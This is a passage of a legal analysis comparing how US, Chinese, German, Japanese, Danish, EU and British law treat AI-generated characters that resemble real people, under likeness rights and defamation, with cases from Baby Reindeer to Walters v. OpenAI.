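Under the bill, a person can be liable for making an unauthorized replica available to the public. Offering a tool can also make them liable, but only if the tool is aimed at "a specifically identified individual or individuals". The tool must also be primarily designed to make unauthorized replicas of them, have little other commercial use, or be marketed for that purpose. A LoRA file trained on one actress's photographs would meet these conditions. A general image generator would not, even if it tended to draw her face when the prompt named nobody. A safe harbour would also protect the generator's maker from liability for pictures that users publish, so the risk would fall on those users.

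That publisher must know that the material is an unauthorized replica, or must willfully avoid finding out. A company that runs its own persona, rather than a platform for users' uploads, also escapes liability if it takes the material down as soon as feasible after learning of the problem. An operator whose generated face happens to look like a stranger would thus owe nothing unless the stranger complained and it failed to change the face promptly. If it refused, it would owe at least $25,000 for each work containing the replica. Two hundred pictures of the same persona could cost $5 million if each counted as a separate work and people could recognize the stranger in each one.

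When the Senate Judiciary Committee rewrote the bill in June 2026, it exempted publishers from liability if the resemblance is "purely coincidental" and the real person either lacks public recognition or has a voice or likeness without commercial value. A disclaimer doesn't count as evidence of coincidence, and labelling the character as AI-generated is not a defence.

The rule does not protect a publisher whose character accidentally resembles a celebrity. Suppose that 10,000 living people have both public recognition and a commercially valuable face. If face-matching software makes one false match per million comparisons, about one generated face in 100 would match at least one of these people, so a company that generated a million faces would have about 10,000 matches. Far fewer would be "readily identifiable" to viewers, since software matches many pairs that people would not confuse.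 But a company that learned of a real resemblance would have to give up the character, even if the resemblance was accidental. The rule might or might not cover Briony Monroe, a working actress whom most people had not heard of before the Tilly Norwood dispute.

Sky, the ChatGPT voice that many listeners took for Scarlett Johansson's, would be a harder case. The voice was realistic and computer-generated, and Johansson is famous, so OpenAI could not have defended the resemblance as a coincidence once she complained. Yet if OpenAI's account is accurate, Sky was also an authorized replica of the unnamed actress, who would have the same right in her own voice, and the bill has no rule for two people who sound alike.

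### What the bill excludes

The bill exempts replicas in genuine news reports, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, as well as uses that are "fleeting or negligible". It also exempts documentaries and biographical works, including partly fictionalized ones, if they portray the person "as the individual" and don't create a false impression that the person took part. Advertisements for exempt works are also exempt if the replica is relevant to the work. None of these exemptions applies to sexually explicit material.

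Fiction has no general exemption. A film about Johansson could use a replica of her, within limits, but a film that gave her face to an invented detective would need another exemption. A synthetic performer always plays someone invented, so if Norwood were recognizable as Monroe, the biographical exemption would not help Norwood's makers. A background character like the drag queen in *Q-Force* might qualify for the exemption for fleeting uses, but a cartoon would not be realistic enough to need it.

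The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the exemptions form a closed list, so speech that the First Amendment protects could be illegal because it fits none of them. Invented roles are an example. A defendant could still raise the First Amendment directly, since no statute can override it, but would have to pay for a lawsuit. Cato also points out that an angry subject could dispute terms such as "bona fide" and "consistent with the public interest". In the committee debate, Senator Peter Welch defended the bill by citing an AI-generated advertisement attacking a member of Congress, which he said "was not satire".

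### Takedowns and the Senate floor

Cato worries more about the takedown system. A person who finds an unauthorized replica could notify the platform, which would have to remove it quickly and block later uploads of the same file. A platform that had made no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work. Cato cites a trade association's estimate that about 1,300 uploads could produce about $1 billion in liability. It also cites studies that found between 5% and 70% of notices under the similar copyright system were false or improper.

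Platforms have more trouble judging claims of resemblance than copyright claims. A platform can compare a pirated film with the original, but it has no reliable way to tell whether a generated face is "readily identifiable" as someone its staff have never seen. Under the bill, a platform that reasonably but wrongly believed the material was not a replica would owe only actual damages, and anyone who sent a notice without considering the exemptions in good faith would owe at least $25,000. A cautious platform might still find it cheaper to delete the face, since the bill does not require it to restore material after the uploader objects.

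Some objections exaggerate the bill's reach. *Tell Congress* (2026), a post on the EFF's Deeplinks blog, describes the right as covering someone's "look, voice, and general style", but the bill's definition does not include style. Cato writes that the bill would outlaw building a tool capable of making a likeness without authorization. The tool clause is much narrower because it includes the words "specifically identified". FIRE, a free-speech group, objected that an earlier version turned a narrow protection into a broad property right. That description still fits, because the new right would extend beyond advertising and protect people who are not famous.

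The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act by voice vote on 18 June 2026. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that Senators Alex Padilla, Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt raised concerns, mostly about free speech. TikTok and YouTube supported the bill, while the tech trade group NetChoice warned that platforms would remove lawful material. Its chief sponsor, Chris Coons, called it a "real compromise" and argued that every American should decide how their voice and likeness are used. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), the announcement from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, had presented the bill mainly as protection against scammers and online predators.

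On 30 September, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block, and Cruz blocked it. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which relays a Politico report, he said that the AI pictures President Trump shares, or satire from The Onion, might break the law. Blackburn replied that the bill was aimed at scams and did not threaten speech. Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

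Cruz's objection left the bill on the Senate's calendar without a vote. The House Judiciary Committee had not taken up the companion bill as of late June, according to *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026). If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Tennessee, New York and the Copyright Office

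Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, is broader than the federal bill in some respects. It protects a person's name and photograph as well as voice and likeness, and it covers simulated voices even if they are not made by a computer, so it could apply to a human imitator. Like the federal bill, it covers tools whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. Donaldson notes that the federal bill would not override the Act, because the bill preserves state claims regarding digital replicas if those claims existed on 2 January 2025.

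New York regulates advertisements that use synthetic performers, which its statute defines as digitally created figures that give the impression of a human performance but aren't recognizable as any identifiable real performer. Since June 2026, anyone who produces an advertisement there with a synthetic performer must disclose this conspicuously if they know the performer is synthetic. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones.

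The definition treats disputed resemblances oddly. If viewers of an advertisement did not recognize Norwood as any particular person, her makers would have to disclose that she was synthetic. If viewers recognized her as Monroe, she would fall outside the definition, and the issue would be whether Monroe had consented. Neither rule requires makers to check for resemblances before publishing.

In July 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended a federal law on digital replicas in the first part of its report on copyright and AI. Artists had asked for the law to protect artistic style too. The Office advised against this for the time being, because copyright law leaves styles free for others to use and existing law already gives artists some protection against misleading imitation.

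In the lawsuits against Suno, the plaintiffs say that a bandana, a car, a palm tree and a way of rapping together evoke Snoop Dogg. Under the NO FAKES definition, only the voice would count, if it sounded like his, and the cover picture, if it realistically showed his face. The other cues would add nothing, even if many listeners thought of him. The definition also wouldn't cover a written persona with a real woman's career, town and catchphrase, even if many readers recognized her.

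The White House has recommended a wider definition. The RIAA, the American record labels' trade association, quotes the White House's AI framework as calling for protection of people's "voice, likeness, or other identifiable attributes". "Other identifiable attributes" could cover a catchphrase or even a distinctive life story. The phrase would also bring back the uncertainty that Judge Kozinski complained of in Vanna White's case and extend it to every person in the country.

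### Recognizable portraits in China

China's Civil Code defines a portrait as an external image by which people can identify a specific person, and the image need not be realistic. In *Chinese actress Zhao Liying's lawsuit spotlights AI misuse* (Li, 2026), the intellectual-property lawyer Li Yunkai said that an AI-generated image can infringe portrait rights without reproducing someone exactly. He said the key question is whether the general public can identify the person.

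Courts had already applied this idea to characters played by actors. Zhang Jinlai, who played the Monkey King in a famous 1980s television series, sued a game company over its own Monkey King. A Beijing appeal court accepted in 2013 that a character's appearance can fall within the actor's portrait right if the public connects the two closely enough. Zhang lost because the game's monkey looked different from his. An AI-generated character needs an equally close link to a real person's face to fall within that person's portrait right.

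Zhao Liying, one of China's best-known actresses, has reportedly sued the operator of Hongguo Short Drama, an app for very short serials, and its parent company, Douyin. A hearing is scheduled in Beijing for 10 November 2026, according to the court notice. Users of the social network Weibo had posted clips from AI-generated dramas whose characters had faces and voices similar to hers. Other actors, including Xiao Zhan and Yang Zi, have had similar disputes. China's broadcasting regulator has begun a two-month campaign that covers "face theft" and "voice theft".

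Li Yunkai said that comments under a video can help to show that viewers recognize someone. Comments are easy to collect and come from the character's real audience, but viewers read one another's comments. Once someone has named Zhao, later viewers look for her in the character, as listeners heard Johansson in Sky after Altman's post. Comments that named her independently, in different places and before the dispute became news, would be much stronger evidence than many replies to the first person who noticed.

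China's Civil Code extends the rules on portraits to voices. In 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a voice actress whose recordings a company had used to build a text-to-speech product, because listeners could connect the synthetic voice with her. The Supreme People's Court issued a more detailed opinion in September 2026. Li reports that it covers training an AI on someone's voice without consent, imitating their timbre, intonation and pronunciation, and generating speech that people can recognize as theirs. Recognition is still essential, so an AI voice trained on an actor's voice may fall outside this description if it sounds like nobody in particular.

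### Look-alikes in Germany and Japan

German law has required consent for publishing someone's portrait since 1907, with exceptions for news and art. A portrait doesn't have to show the person's face. In 1979 the Federal Court of Justice held that a photograph of a professional goalkeeper from behind was his portrait, because people could recognize him by his build, posture and hair. Recognition by acquaintances can be enough, and German courts also applied this standard in the dispute over the novel *Esra*. According to Li Yunkai, a Chinese court would instead consider whether the general public could recognize the person.

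The same court has applied the portrait right to look-alikes. A 1999 case concerned an advertisement that restaged a famous scene from the film *The Blue Angel* with another woman in Marlene Dietrich's place, and the court treated the picture as a portrait of Dietrich. In 2022 it also treated posters for a tribute show, on which a singer looked deceptively like Tina Turner, as portraits of Turner. She still lost, because artistic freedom allows a show to advertise with a look-alike as long as the poster doesn't falsely suggest that the star supports the show or takes part.

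These rulings fit generated characters well, because they let a court treat a picture of one person, or of nobody, as a portrait of someone else. But in both cases the advertiser had deliberately evoked a star. If the resemblance is accidental and the maker had never heard of the claimant, it is unclear whether the picture is a portrait of the claimant. A rule based only on recognition by acquaintances could give many people a claim over the same realistic generated face. German courts could avoid this by requiring something beyond resemblance, such as a costume, scene or other context that points viewers to the claimant.

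In August 2025, a Berlin court ordered a YouTuber to pay €4,000, the estimated price of a licence, for using an AI voice in two videos. The voice sounded like Manfred Lehmann, the actor who dubs Bruce Willis into German. The claim did not depend on the use of Lehmann's name.

Japan's right of publicity comes from the courts and covers less. In 2012 its Supreme Court rejected a claim by the 1970s pop duo Pink Lady over photographs of them that a magazine had printed with an article about dieting to their dance routines. The court held that a use infringes if its sole purpose is to exploit the power of a person's name or portrait to attract customers, for example by selling pictures of the person or using them in advertising. An operator that did not know a persona resembled anyone would have a strong defence, because it could hardly have meant to exploit the resemblance.

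### Denmark's proposal and the EU's AI Act

Denmark announced a plan in 2025 to add protection against deepfakes to its copyright law. The draft would let people object when someone shares a realistic, digitally generated imitation of their appearance, voice or other personal characteristics without their consent. Protection would last for 50 years after death, with exceptions for satire and parody. "Personal characteristics" is broader than "visual likeness" and might include a manner of moving. The draft would not cover a character that exists only as text, however, because the imitation must be realistic.

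The Danish government intended the law to take effect on 31 March 2026, but it is uncertain whether it has. PoliticsHome describes Denmark only as having "proposed" the protection.

The EU's AI Act, which applies in both Denmark and Germany, requires anyone who uses an AI system to make a "deep fake" to disclose that it is artificial. The duty is lighter for evidently creative or fictional works. The Act defines a deep fake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic. It does not give people a right to forbid the use of their likeness.

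If "resembles" meant similarity alone, it could cover almost any realistic face, since even a strict face-recognition system would match a generated face with thousands of living people. A narrower reading, in which viewers must take the picture for a particular existing person, better fits the purpose of preventing deception. The choice may matter little in practice, because the definition also includes places. A picture of an invented baker in front of a real harbour could need a label because of the harbour.

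Karabegovic (2026), in *Deepfakes, the Right of Publicity, and the Right to One's Own Image*, compares American and European law and concludes that European law protects people more broadly, especially on social media. Karabegovic also finds that in both systems, practical obstacles to enforcing these rights remain and courts must weigh the rights against freedom of expression.

### Britain has no image right

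A celebrity in Britain usually has to rely on passing off, a claim designed to stop traders from misleading customers. The claimant must show a reputation with customers, a misrepresentation and damage. The law firm Stevens & Bolton cites the racing driver Eddie Irvine and the singer Rihanna, who both stopped uses of their image that falsely implied an endorsement. A radio station's brochure had included a picture of Irvine, altered so that he seemed to be listening to the station. Monroe would have difficulty with such a claim, because few viewers who saw a resemblance would conclude that she had endorsed Norwood. The woman in Ormsquay would find it harder still, unless the app misled customers of her bakery.

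The government acknowledged the gap in a report on copyright and AI published on 18 March 2026. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, the government committed to exploring further protection, possibly including a new personality right.

On 30 November, performers including Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and Olivia Colman called for such a right in an open letter to the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy. Their union, Equity (2026), had already made the same request. Reports differ on how many people signed. The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* (2026) gives 5,000 Equity members, while Bryant's *Cate Blanchett, Kate Winslet Urge UK Government to Combat AI Deepfakes* (2026) gives more than 6,000. According to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026), The Guardian counted just over two dozen, perhaps because it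 included only the well-known names.

The signatories want everyone, including politicians and the public, to have rights over their "voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness". This is wider than the NO FAKES definition, and the inclusion of mannerisms would matter to Monroe, who believes that Norwood's makers used her performance as well as her face. But the signatories ask only to be able to prevent "malicious" replicas. A synthetic performer that has someone's smile by accident is not malicious, so the performers' proposal might not cover it. Mannerisms are also harder to attribute than faces, because many actors share gestures such as a tilt of the head, and no false match rate has been established for them.

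### The definitions compared

| Law or proposal | What it covers | Whose recognition counts | A character built only from written hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| NO FAKES Act (US bill) | Highly realistic computer-generated voice or visual likeness | Not stated | Outside |
| ELVIS Act (Tennessee) | Name, photograph, likeness and voice, including a simulated voice | Not stated | Outside if the name is invented |
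| Synthetic-performer rule (New York) | Generated performers in advertisements who are not recognizable as a real performer | Not stated | Outside |
| Civil Code (China) | External image by which people can identify someone; voice by analogy | The general public, according to Li Yunkai | Outside the portrait and voice rules |
| Portrait right (Germany) | Recognizable image, including a look-alike | Acquaintances can be enough | Outside the portrait right |
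| Right of publicity (Japan) | Use of a name or portrait solely to exploit its power to attract customers | Not stated | Probably outside |
| Copyright amendment (Denmark, proposed in 2025) | Realistic generated imitation of personal characteristics | Not stated | Probably outside |
| AI Act (EU) | Image, audio or video that resembles existing persons and falsely appears authentic | Not stated | Outside |
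| Passing off (Britain) | Misrepresentation that damages a trader's reputation | Customers | Outside unless it misleads customers |

As a text character, the rower is outside nearly all of these rules, even at step (d), when the brief fits one woman in Ormsquay and uses her catchphrase. That changes if the operator adds a realistic face that looks like the woman's. Under the NO FAKES bill, the operator would be safe until it learned of the resemblance, and could then remove the face. If it kept the face, it could argue that the resemblance was a coincidence. The woman's Olympic career might count as public recognition, but her face probably has no commercial value, which would be enough for the operator if the resemblance was purely coincidental. That might be hard to argue if the catchphrase came from her interviews. Her chances would be best in Germany, where recognition by her customers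 could be enough, and the town, the bakery and the catchphrase would all help them recognize her. A court in China might ask whether the general public recognized her, which is less likely because most of the public has never been to Ormsquay.

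## Defamation and fiction that readers take to be about someone

Defamation law covers written characters more readily than image rights do, because it has always dealt mainly with words. A claimant sues over a false statement of fact that damages her reputation. She must show that the statement is "of and concerning" her, meaning that readers understand it to be about her, even if it doesn't name her. Recognition alone gives her no claim, so if the rower is honest and kind, the woman in Ormsquay cannot sue for defamation even if the whole town recognizes her.

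### Readers who know the claimant

American judges often follow the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of state law. It is published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Under section 564, a statement concerns the person to whom its recipient "correctly, or mistakenly but reasonably, understands that it was intended to refer". Readers can be reasonably mistaken about what the author intended, but they must believe that the author meant a particular person, so a novel that merely reminds them of a neighbour is not about the neighbour under this rule.

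A private person unknown to the public can still be identifiable, because the readers who count are those who know enough to make the link. Even one such reader can be enough, although a small audience usually means small damages. In defamation, unlike in most publicity claims, the main injury often comes from being recognized by people who know the claimant, because someone like a baker depends on their good opinion.

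English courts consider the same readers but disregard the author's intent. In 1908 the *Sunday Chronicle* printed a humorous sketch about a motor festival in Dieppe, where a churchwarden from Peckham named Artemus Jones enjoyed himself with a woman who was not his wife. The newspaper said it had made him up. A real barrister named Thomas Artemus Jones sued, and friends of his testified that they had thought the sketch was about him. He was not a churchwarden and did not live in Peckham, but the name Artemus was rare enough to identify him anyway. A jury awarded him £1,750, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the award in *Hulton v Jones* (1910).

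*Morgan v Odhams Press* (1971) concerned a newspaper report that a dog-doping gang had kidnapped a young woman who worked at a kennel. She had in fact been staying with Johnny Morgan, and six people who had seen them together took him for one of the kidnappers. The report neither named nor described him. A majority of the House of Lords held that a report needs no "key or pointer" to the claimant if readers with special knowledge could reasonably take it to refer to him. The judges also allowed for the fact that people read newspapers quickly, without checking every detail against what they know.

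In *O'Shea v MGN* (2001), the *Sunday Mirror* had published an advertisement for a pornographic website showing a model who looked almost exactly like the claimant. The judge accepted that people who knew the claimant could reasonably think the picture was of her, which would have been enough under *Hulton*. He still rejected the claim, because requiring publishers to check whether a photograph resembles any living person would restrict free expression too much. Face-search software has not made that check much easier, because it would match a generated face with thousands of strangers and the publisher could not tell which of them might complain.

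### Which details matched

A fictional character always differs in some details from the real person readers take it to be. Four American cases, about two novels, a television episode and a film, show how judges weigh those differences.

| Case | Details that matched | Details that did not | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bindrim v. Mitchell* (1979) | An unusual form of therapy; dialogue close to recordings of real sessions | Name, hair, build, professional title | Claimant won |
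| *Springer v. Viking Press* (1982) | First name, build, parts of her background | Surname, way of life | Claim dismissed |
| *Batra v. Wolf* (2008) | First name, profession, ethnicity, baldness, a link to a corruption scandal | Surname | Claim allowed to proceed |
| *Greene v. Paramount* (2018) | Same brokerage firm, legal training, a toupee | Name, nickname, personal and criminal history | Claim dismissed |

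Paul Bindrim, a Californian psychologist, ran group therapy sessions in which the patients were naked. The novelist Gwen Davis Mitchell attended one after promising in writing not to write about it, and then published *Touching*, in which a psychiatrist named Simon Herford leads similar sessions and talks crudely to his patients. Herford is fat with long white hair, whereas Bindrim was clean-shaven with short hair. These differences did not protect Mitchell when Bindrim sued for libel, because hardly anyone else ran such sessions. A dissenting judge objected that the therapy was the only real link between Herford and Bindrim, so the court had in effect punished a novel for being untrue.

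In *Springer*, a novelist's former girlfriend named Lisa sued over a prostitute named Lisa in his book. The New York court required a portrait so close that a reader who knew the real person would have no difficulty linking the two. A shared first name and build did not meet that standard, because many women in the city had both.

*Batra* involved an episode of *Law & Order* about a corrupt lawyer named Ravi Patel. According to the evidence before the court, only six lawyers in New York City were named Ravi, and only Ravi Batra also matched the character's age and appearance. Newspapers had already mentioned Batra in coverage of a scandal over Brooklyn judges, so even viewers who had never met him could connect him to the character.

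Andrew Greene had been a senior executive at Stratton Oakmont, the firm portrayed in *The Wolf of Wall Street*. He said that Nicky Koskoff, a broker who takes drugs and breaks the law, was a portrait of him. The filmmakers replied that Koskoff was a composite of three people. Greene's remaining claim required actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. He lost because the filmmakers had changed the character's name and history and did not believe that anyone would take Koskoff for him. A federal appeals court agreed in 2020. Making Koskoff a composite protected the filmmakers because it was evidence of what they believed, so it would have protected them even if some of Greene's former colleagues had recognized him in the character.

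### Invented misconduct

An invented crime makes a character defamatory, but it also makes the character less like the real person. If every difference counts against identification, inventing worse conduct strengthens the writer's defence. The court in *Springer* came close to this result by relying on how different the fictional prostitute's life was from the claimant's.

Other courts, including the majority in *Bindrim*, have in effect set the accusations aside. They ask first whether the neutral details identify the claimant, and then whether readers would take the accusation as a fact about her. This is the better method, because most readers know only part of a person's life. A close friend knows that the baker has never been to prison, so the friend sees the prison term as a mismatch. A customer who knows only about her bakery and her rowing career might believe that she had been.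 In Tversky's terms, a feature that only the character has should count against similarity only if the audience knows that the real person lacks it.

Readers of fiction may also recognize someone and assume that the author made up the rest. In *Pring v. Penthouse* (1982), a former Miss Wyoming won at trial over a magazine story in which a Miss Wyoming made men levitate during sex. The appeals court reversed because no reader could take this as a statement of fact. Believable inventions, such as a theft or a drink-driving conviction, are therefore more dangerous to the real person than wild ones.

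### *Baby Reindeer*

The Netflix series *Baby Reindeer* was released on 11 April 2024. The comedian Richard Gadd wrote it from his own experience and plays Donny, a version of himself who is stalked by a woman named Martha. Less than two minutes into the first episode, the words "This is a true story" appear on screen. Gadd told *GQ* that the makers had disguised the real woman so thoroughly that he doubted she would recognize herself.

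Viewers identified Fiona Harvey as Martha within days, and her complaint in *Harvey v. Netflix* (2024) describes how. In a running joke, Martha asks Donny to hang her curtains, which the other characters take as a euphemism for sex. A 2014 message about curtains from Harvey's account to Gadd's was still publicly searchable on X. Martha and Harvey were also both Scottish lawyers in London, about twenty years older than Gadd. A newspaper had reported that each of them was accused of stalking another lawyer. Harvey says that the actress Jessica Gunning also matched her looks and way of speaking. Strangers telephoned Harvey, and one death threat on TikTok received 7,000 likes.

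Gadd's own name was the most useful cue. London may have hundreds of middle-aged Scottish lawyers, but far fewer people had written to Gadd, and viewers could look through the messages. When one character is openly a real person, the candidates for the characters around him narrow to the people in his life. The remark about curtains then helped viewers identify the person, as the rower's catchphrase does, except that anyone could find the remark with a search engine.

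Martha has served a prison sentence for stalking, and in the last episode she pleads guilty to stalking Donny. She sexually assaults him, attacks him in a pub and waits outside his home for up to 16 hours a day. Harvey denies all of this and attached to her complaint a certificate showing that she had no convictions. According to The Irish Times, Gadd alleges that she stalked him for years, pinched him and sent him thousands of messages, but says that the police gave her a harassment warning and that she did not go to prison.

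Harvey sued Netflix in California in June 2024 for $170 million. On 27 September, Judge Gary Klausner allowed her claims for defamation and intentional infliction of emotional distress to proceed, and dismissed her claims for negligence, violation of her right of publicity and punitive damages. Two media lawyers, Hervey and Lincenberg (2024), go through his reasons in *Based on a (NOT) True Story*. Klausner accepted that many people shared Martha's broad characteristics, but thought it very likely that only Harvey had both been accused in the press of stalking a lawyer and written to Gadd on social media. Netflix objected that viewers had to do research to identify her. Klausner thought the research was easy and that Gadd's interview could be read as inviting it.

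Netflix also argued that Harvey's actual conduct was close enough to Martha's. Klausner replied that there is "a major difference between stalking and being convicted of stalking". He treated Harvey as a public figure for the purposes of this dispute, so she needed to show actual malice. The opening card hurt Netflix most on this point. Gadd's earlier stage play had claimed only to be *based on* a true story, and the *Sunday Times* had reported that Netflix asked for the stronger wording despite Gadd's reservations. Each episode ended with a notice that the makers had fictionalized parts of it. According to MLRC's *Defamation Lawsuit against Baby Reindeer Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge found the opening card outweighed the notice.

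The card also removes the difficulty with invented misconduct. Viewers who believe it will look for a real Martha, as Manley's readers looked for the people behind her characters, and will assume that whoever they find has Martha's convictions. Gadd said in a sworn declaration, quoted in Mondaq's *Netflix's Baby Reindeer Prances Its Way Into Court on Defamation Claims*, that the series was "emotionally true" but "not a beat-by-beat recounting", which few viewers would infer from the card.

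Hervey and Lincenberg thought the judge's finding on identification was thin and suggested that the makers could have turned Martha into an accountant or an Australian. Those changes probably would not have hidden Harvey, because the message about curtains would still have turned up in a search of what people had written to Gadd. Their advice to avoid the words "true story" is sounder, since without the card viewers would have had less reason to search or to believe what they saw.

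Netflix appealed, and the judge suspended the case on 11 October 2024, according to the docket on PacerMonitor. A year later the same appeals court decided an unrelated case, *Gopher Media v. Melone*. *Ninth Circuit Removes Right to Immediate Appeal* (Turner, Laidman and colleagues, 2025) explains that, after this decision, defendants in federal court who invoke California's law against suits that target free speech can no longer appeal immediately when a judge refuses to strike out a claim. Netflix's appeal was of this kind, which is probably why it failed. In October 2026 the court said that it lacked jurisdiction and told Netflix to withdraw the appeal or justify it, according to The A.V. Club's *Netflix still trying, failing to make its Baby Reindeer lawsuit go away*.

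The case reopened in early November. Patton (2026), in *‘Baby Reindeer’ Defamation Suit Reopens After Martha Inspiration Amends Complaint*, reports that Harvey's new complaint is 20 pages longer and seeks over $150 million. Law360's *Netflix Faces Revamped 'Baby Reindeer' Defamation Suit* reports that she also wants the court to revive some of the claims it dismissed. The jury trial is set for May 2027, according to C21Media's *US judge sets May trial date for $150m Baby Reindeer defamation case*. So far a judge has decided only that her claim is strong enough to go ahead. Netflix can still persuade a jury that Martha is not Harvey, that viewers understood the series as drama, or that nobody at the company acted with actual malice.

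### The *Esra* scale

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court faced a harder problem in 2007, because the novel might have hurt its subjects by being accurate. Maxim Biller's *Esra* describes a love affair between a writer and a woman named Esra, including their sex life and the grave illness of Esra's daughter. Biller's former partner and her mother recognized themselves and asked the courts to stop publication. In the first version, Esra and her mother had won the same real prizes as the two women, and few people have won either prize. Biller later replaced them with invented prizes.

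The court began by presuming that a novel is fiction, even when the author took characters from life. Recognition by acquaintances was enough to bring the women's rights into play, but the identification had to be one that readers familiar with the circumstances could hardly avoid, which usually takes many details together. The judges then weighed the women's rights against artistic freedom on a sliding scale:

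- the more closely the character matches the real person, the more seriously the novel interferes with that person's rights;
- the more the portrayal touches on especially protected parts of life, such as sex, illness and children, the more the author must fictionalize it.

The court upheld the ban by five votes to three, based on the former partner's claim. She did not have to say which of the bedroom scenes had happened, because true scenes would expose her and readers who recognized her might believe false ones. The novel portrays the mother harshly but less intimately, and the court sent her claim back to the lower court. She eventually lost. Germany's highest civil court refused the former partner damages in 2009.

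Dissenting judges doubted that comparing a novel with life can show how much of it is invented. They had a point, since a detail can come from life and mean something quite different in a book. The scale is easier to apply to a persona, because its operator has a written brief and can list what matches the real person. Under the scale, a companion app whose character talks about sex would need to disguise a recognizable woman much more thoroughly than an app that gives baking advice. An operator might also receive less protection than Biller did, because a character that sells subscriptions has a weaker claim to be art.

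### AI defamation suits

The defamation suits over AI output so far concern statements about named people. They show how courts treat falsehood and fault, but little about how courts decide whether a character is identifiable as a real person. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and its summary falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. Riehl worked out within about an hour and a half that this was wrong. A Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025.

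The ruling rests on three independent grounds. First, Georgia law requires a statement that readers could reasonably understand as "describing actual facts about the plaintiff", according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). Riehl knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up and had seen repeated warnings, so the judge held that a reader in his position would not have believed the statement without checking. Second, Walters failed to show negligence or actual malice. Third, he conceded that he had suffered no actual damages.

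Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, considers the case so weak that it offers only limited lessons. He notes that if warnings always prevented liability, suits of this kind would be over. The judge did not go that far, because she relied on what Riehl in particular knew. The case would be different if a user had trusted the output and repeated it to others, and someone had lost a job as a result. Tedone (2026) adds that as people rely on AI more, it will become harder to defend the assumption that users doubt what they read.

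*Battle v. Microsoft* comes closer to the problem of mistaken identity. Jeffery Battle is an Air Force veteran, and Jeffrey Battle belonged to a group of Americans who tried to join the Taliban. According to Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft*, Bing merged the two men's biographies in a short summary. The case resembles *Hulton v Jones*, except that both men are real. The different spelling did little to prevent confusion, just as the reference to Peckham in *Hulton* did little to stop readers from taking the fictional character to be the barrister.

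No court has ruled on whether the summary defamed Battle. In *Battle v. Microsoft* (D. Md. 2024), the judge sent the dispute to private arbitration because Battle had held a Microsoft account since 2003 and its terms covered any dispute about the company's services. A persona's operator could include a similar clause, which would probably bind a claimant who uses the app, but not a neighbour who has never opened an account.

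Later claimants have done better at the early stages. In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let part of James Keene's claim against Google proceed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, says that Google's AI summaries described him as serving a life sentence for murder. The software probably confused him with the prisoner he was sent to befriend. He also says that the false summaries continued long after he complained. Unlike Walters, the Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric has evidence of harm, because customers cancelled contracts after a false Google summary, according to Quinn Emanuel. A German court has held Google liable for false claims in its summaries, and Google is challenging the ruling (MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False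 AI-Generated Claims* (2026)).

In the Delaware case *Starbuck v. Google* (Superior Court, 2026), the conservative activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately built bias against him into its model, and says he learned this from the chatbot itself. Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026) calls this theory "sensational". The judge refused to dismiss the case, and Claims Journal (2026) reports that she thought it too early to rule out the allegation. At this stage a judge generally assumes that the claimant's allegations are true. At a trial, the chatbot's account of its own design should carry no more weight as evidence than Grandpa Brian's account of his origins.

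### Fault when the match is an accident

Suppose a model gives a persona a criminal past and the persona happens to match a real woman. Under *Hulton*, the publisher would be liable in England even if it had never heard of her. The Defamation Act 1996 softened this rule by letting a publisher offer a correction, an apology and compensation. If the claimant refuses, the offer is a defence unless the publisher knew or had reason to believe that the words referred to her and were false and defamatory. Since 2013 a claimant must also show serious harm to her reputation, which Tedone thinks is difficult when only a few users see an output or when they doubt it.

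An operator could also argue that the reasoning in *O'Shea* should protect written characters. This argument is weaker for a written brief than for a picture, because nobody can search for every person who resembles a picture, while a search for an Olympic rower with a bakery in a particular town is quick.

Under American law since *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), even a private claimant must show at least negligence, so the result in *Hulton* would probably be different in an American court. The judge in *Walters* held that knowing a model can make mistakes is not negligence alone, and that a claimant must show what a careful publisher would have done differently. An operator with one persona as specific as the rower has little reason to expect a match with a real person, but an operator with a million such personas should expect hundreds of matches. Few of those would matter, because most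 characters do nothing discreditable. A careful operator could therefore check only characters with crimes, affairs or addictions in their past.

If the details came from the training data, nobody at the company chose them, but they are not independent inventions either. Courts usually judge fault by what people knew, and the staff may never have heard of the woman. A negligence claim is better focused on whether the operator knew that models reproduce such material and did nothing to guard against it.

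### What a disclaimer does

The notice that any resemblance to real people is coincidental spread after a libel case over MGM's film *Rasputin and the Empress* (1932). In the film, Rasputin seduces or rapes a Princess Natasha, whose fiancé later kills him. Prince Felix Youssoupoff had taken part in the real killing, and viewers took Natasha for his wife Irina, who had never met Rasputin. An English jury awarded her £25,000 in 1934. MGM had opened the film with a statement that a few of the characters were still alive, which was much the same as what Netflix did ninety years later.

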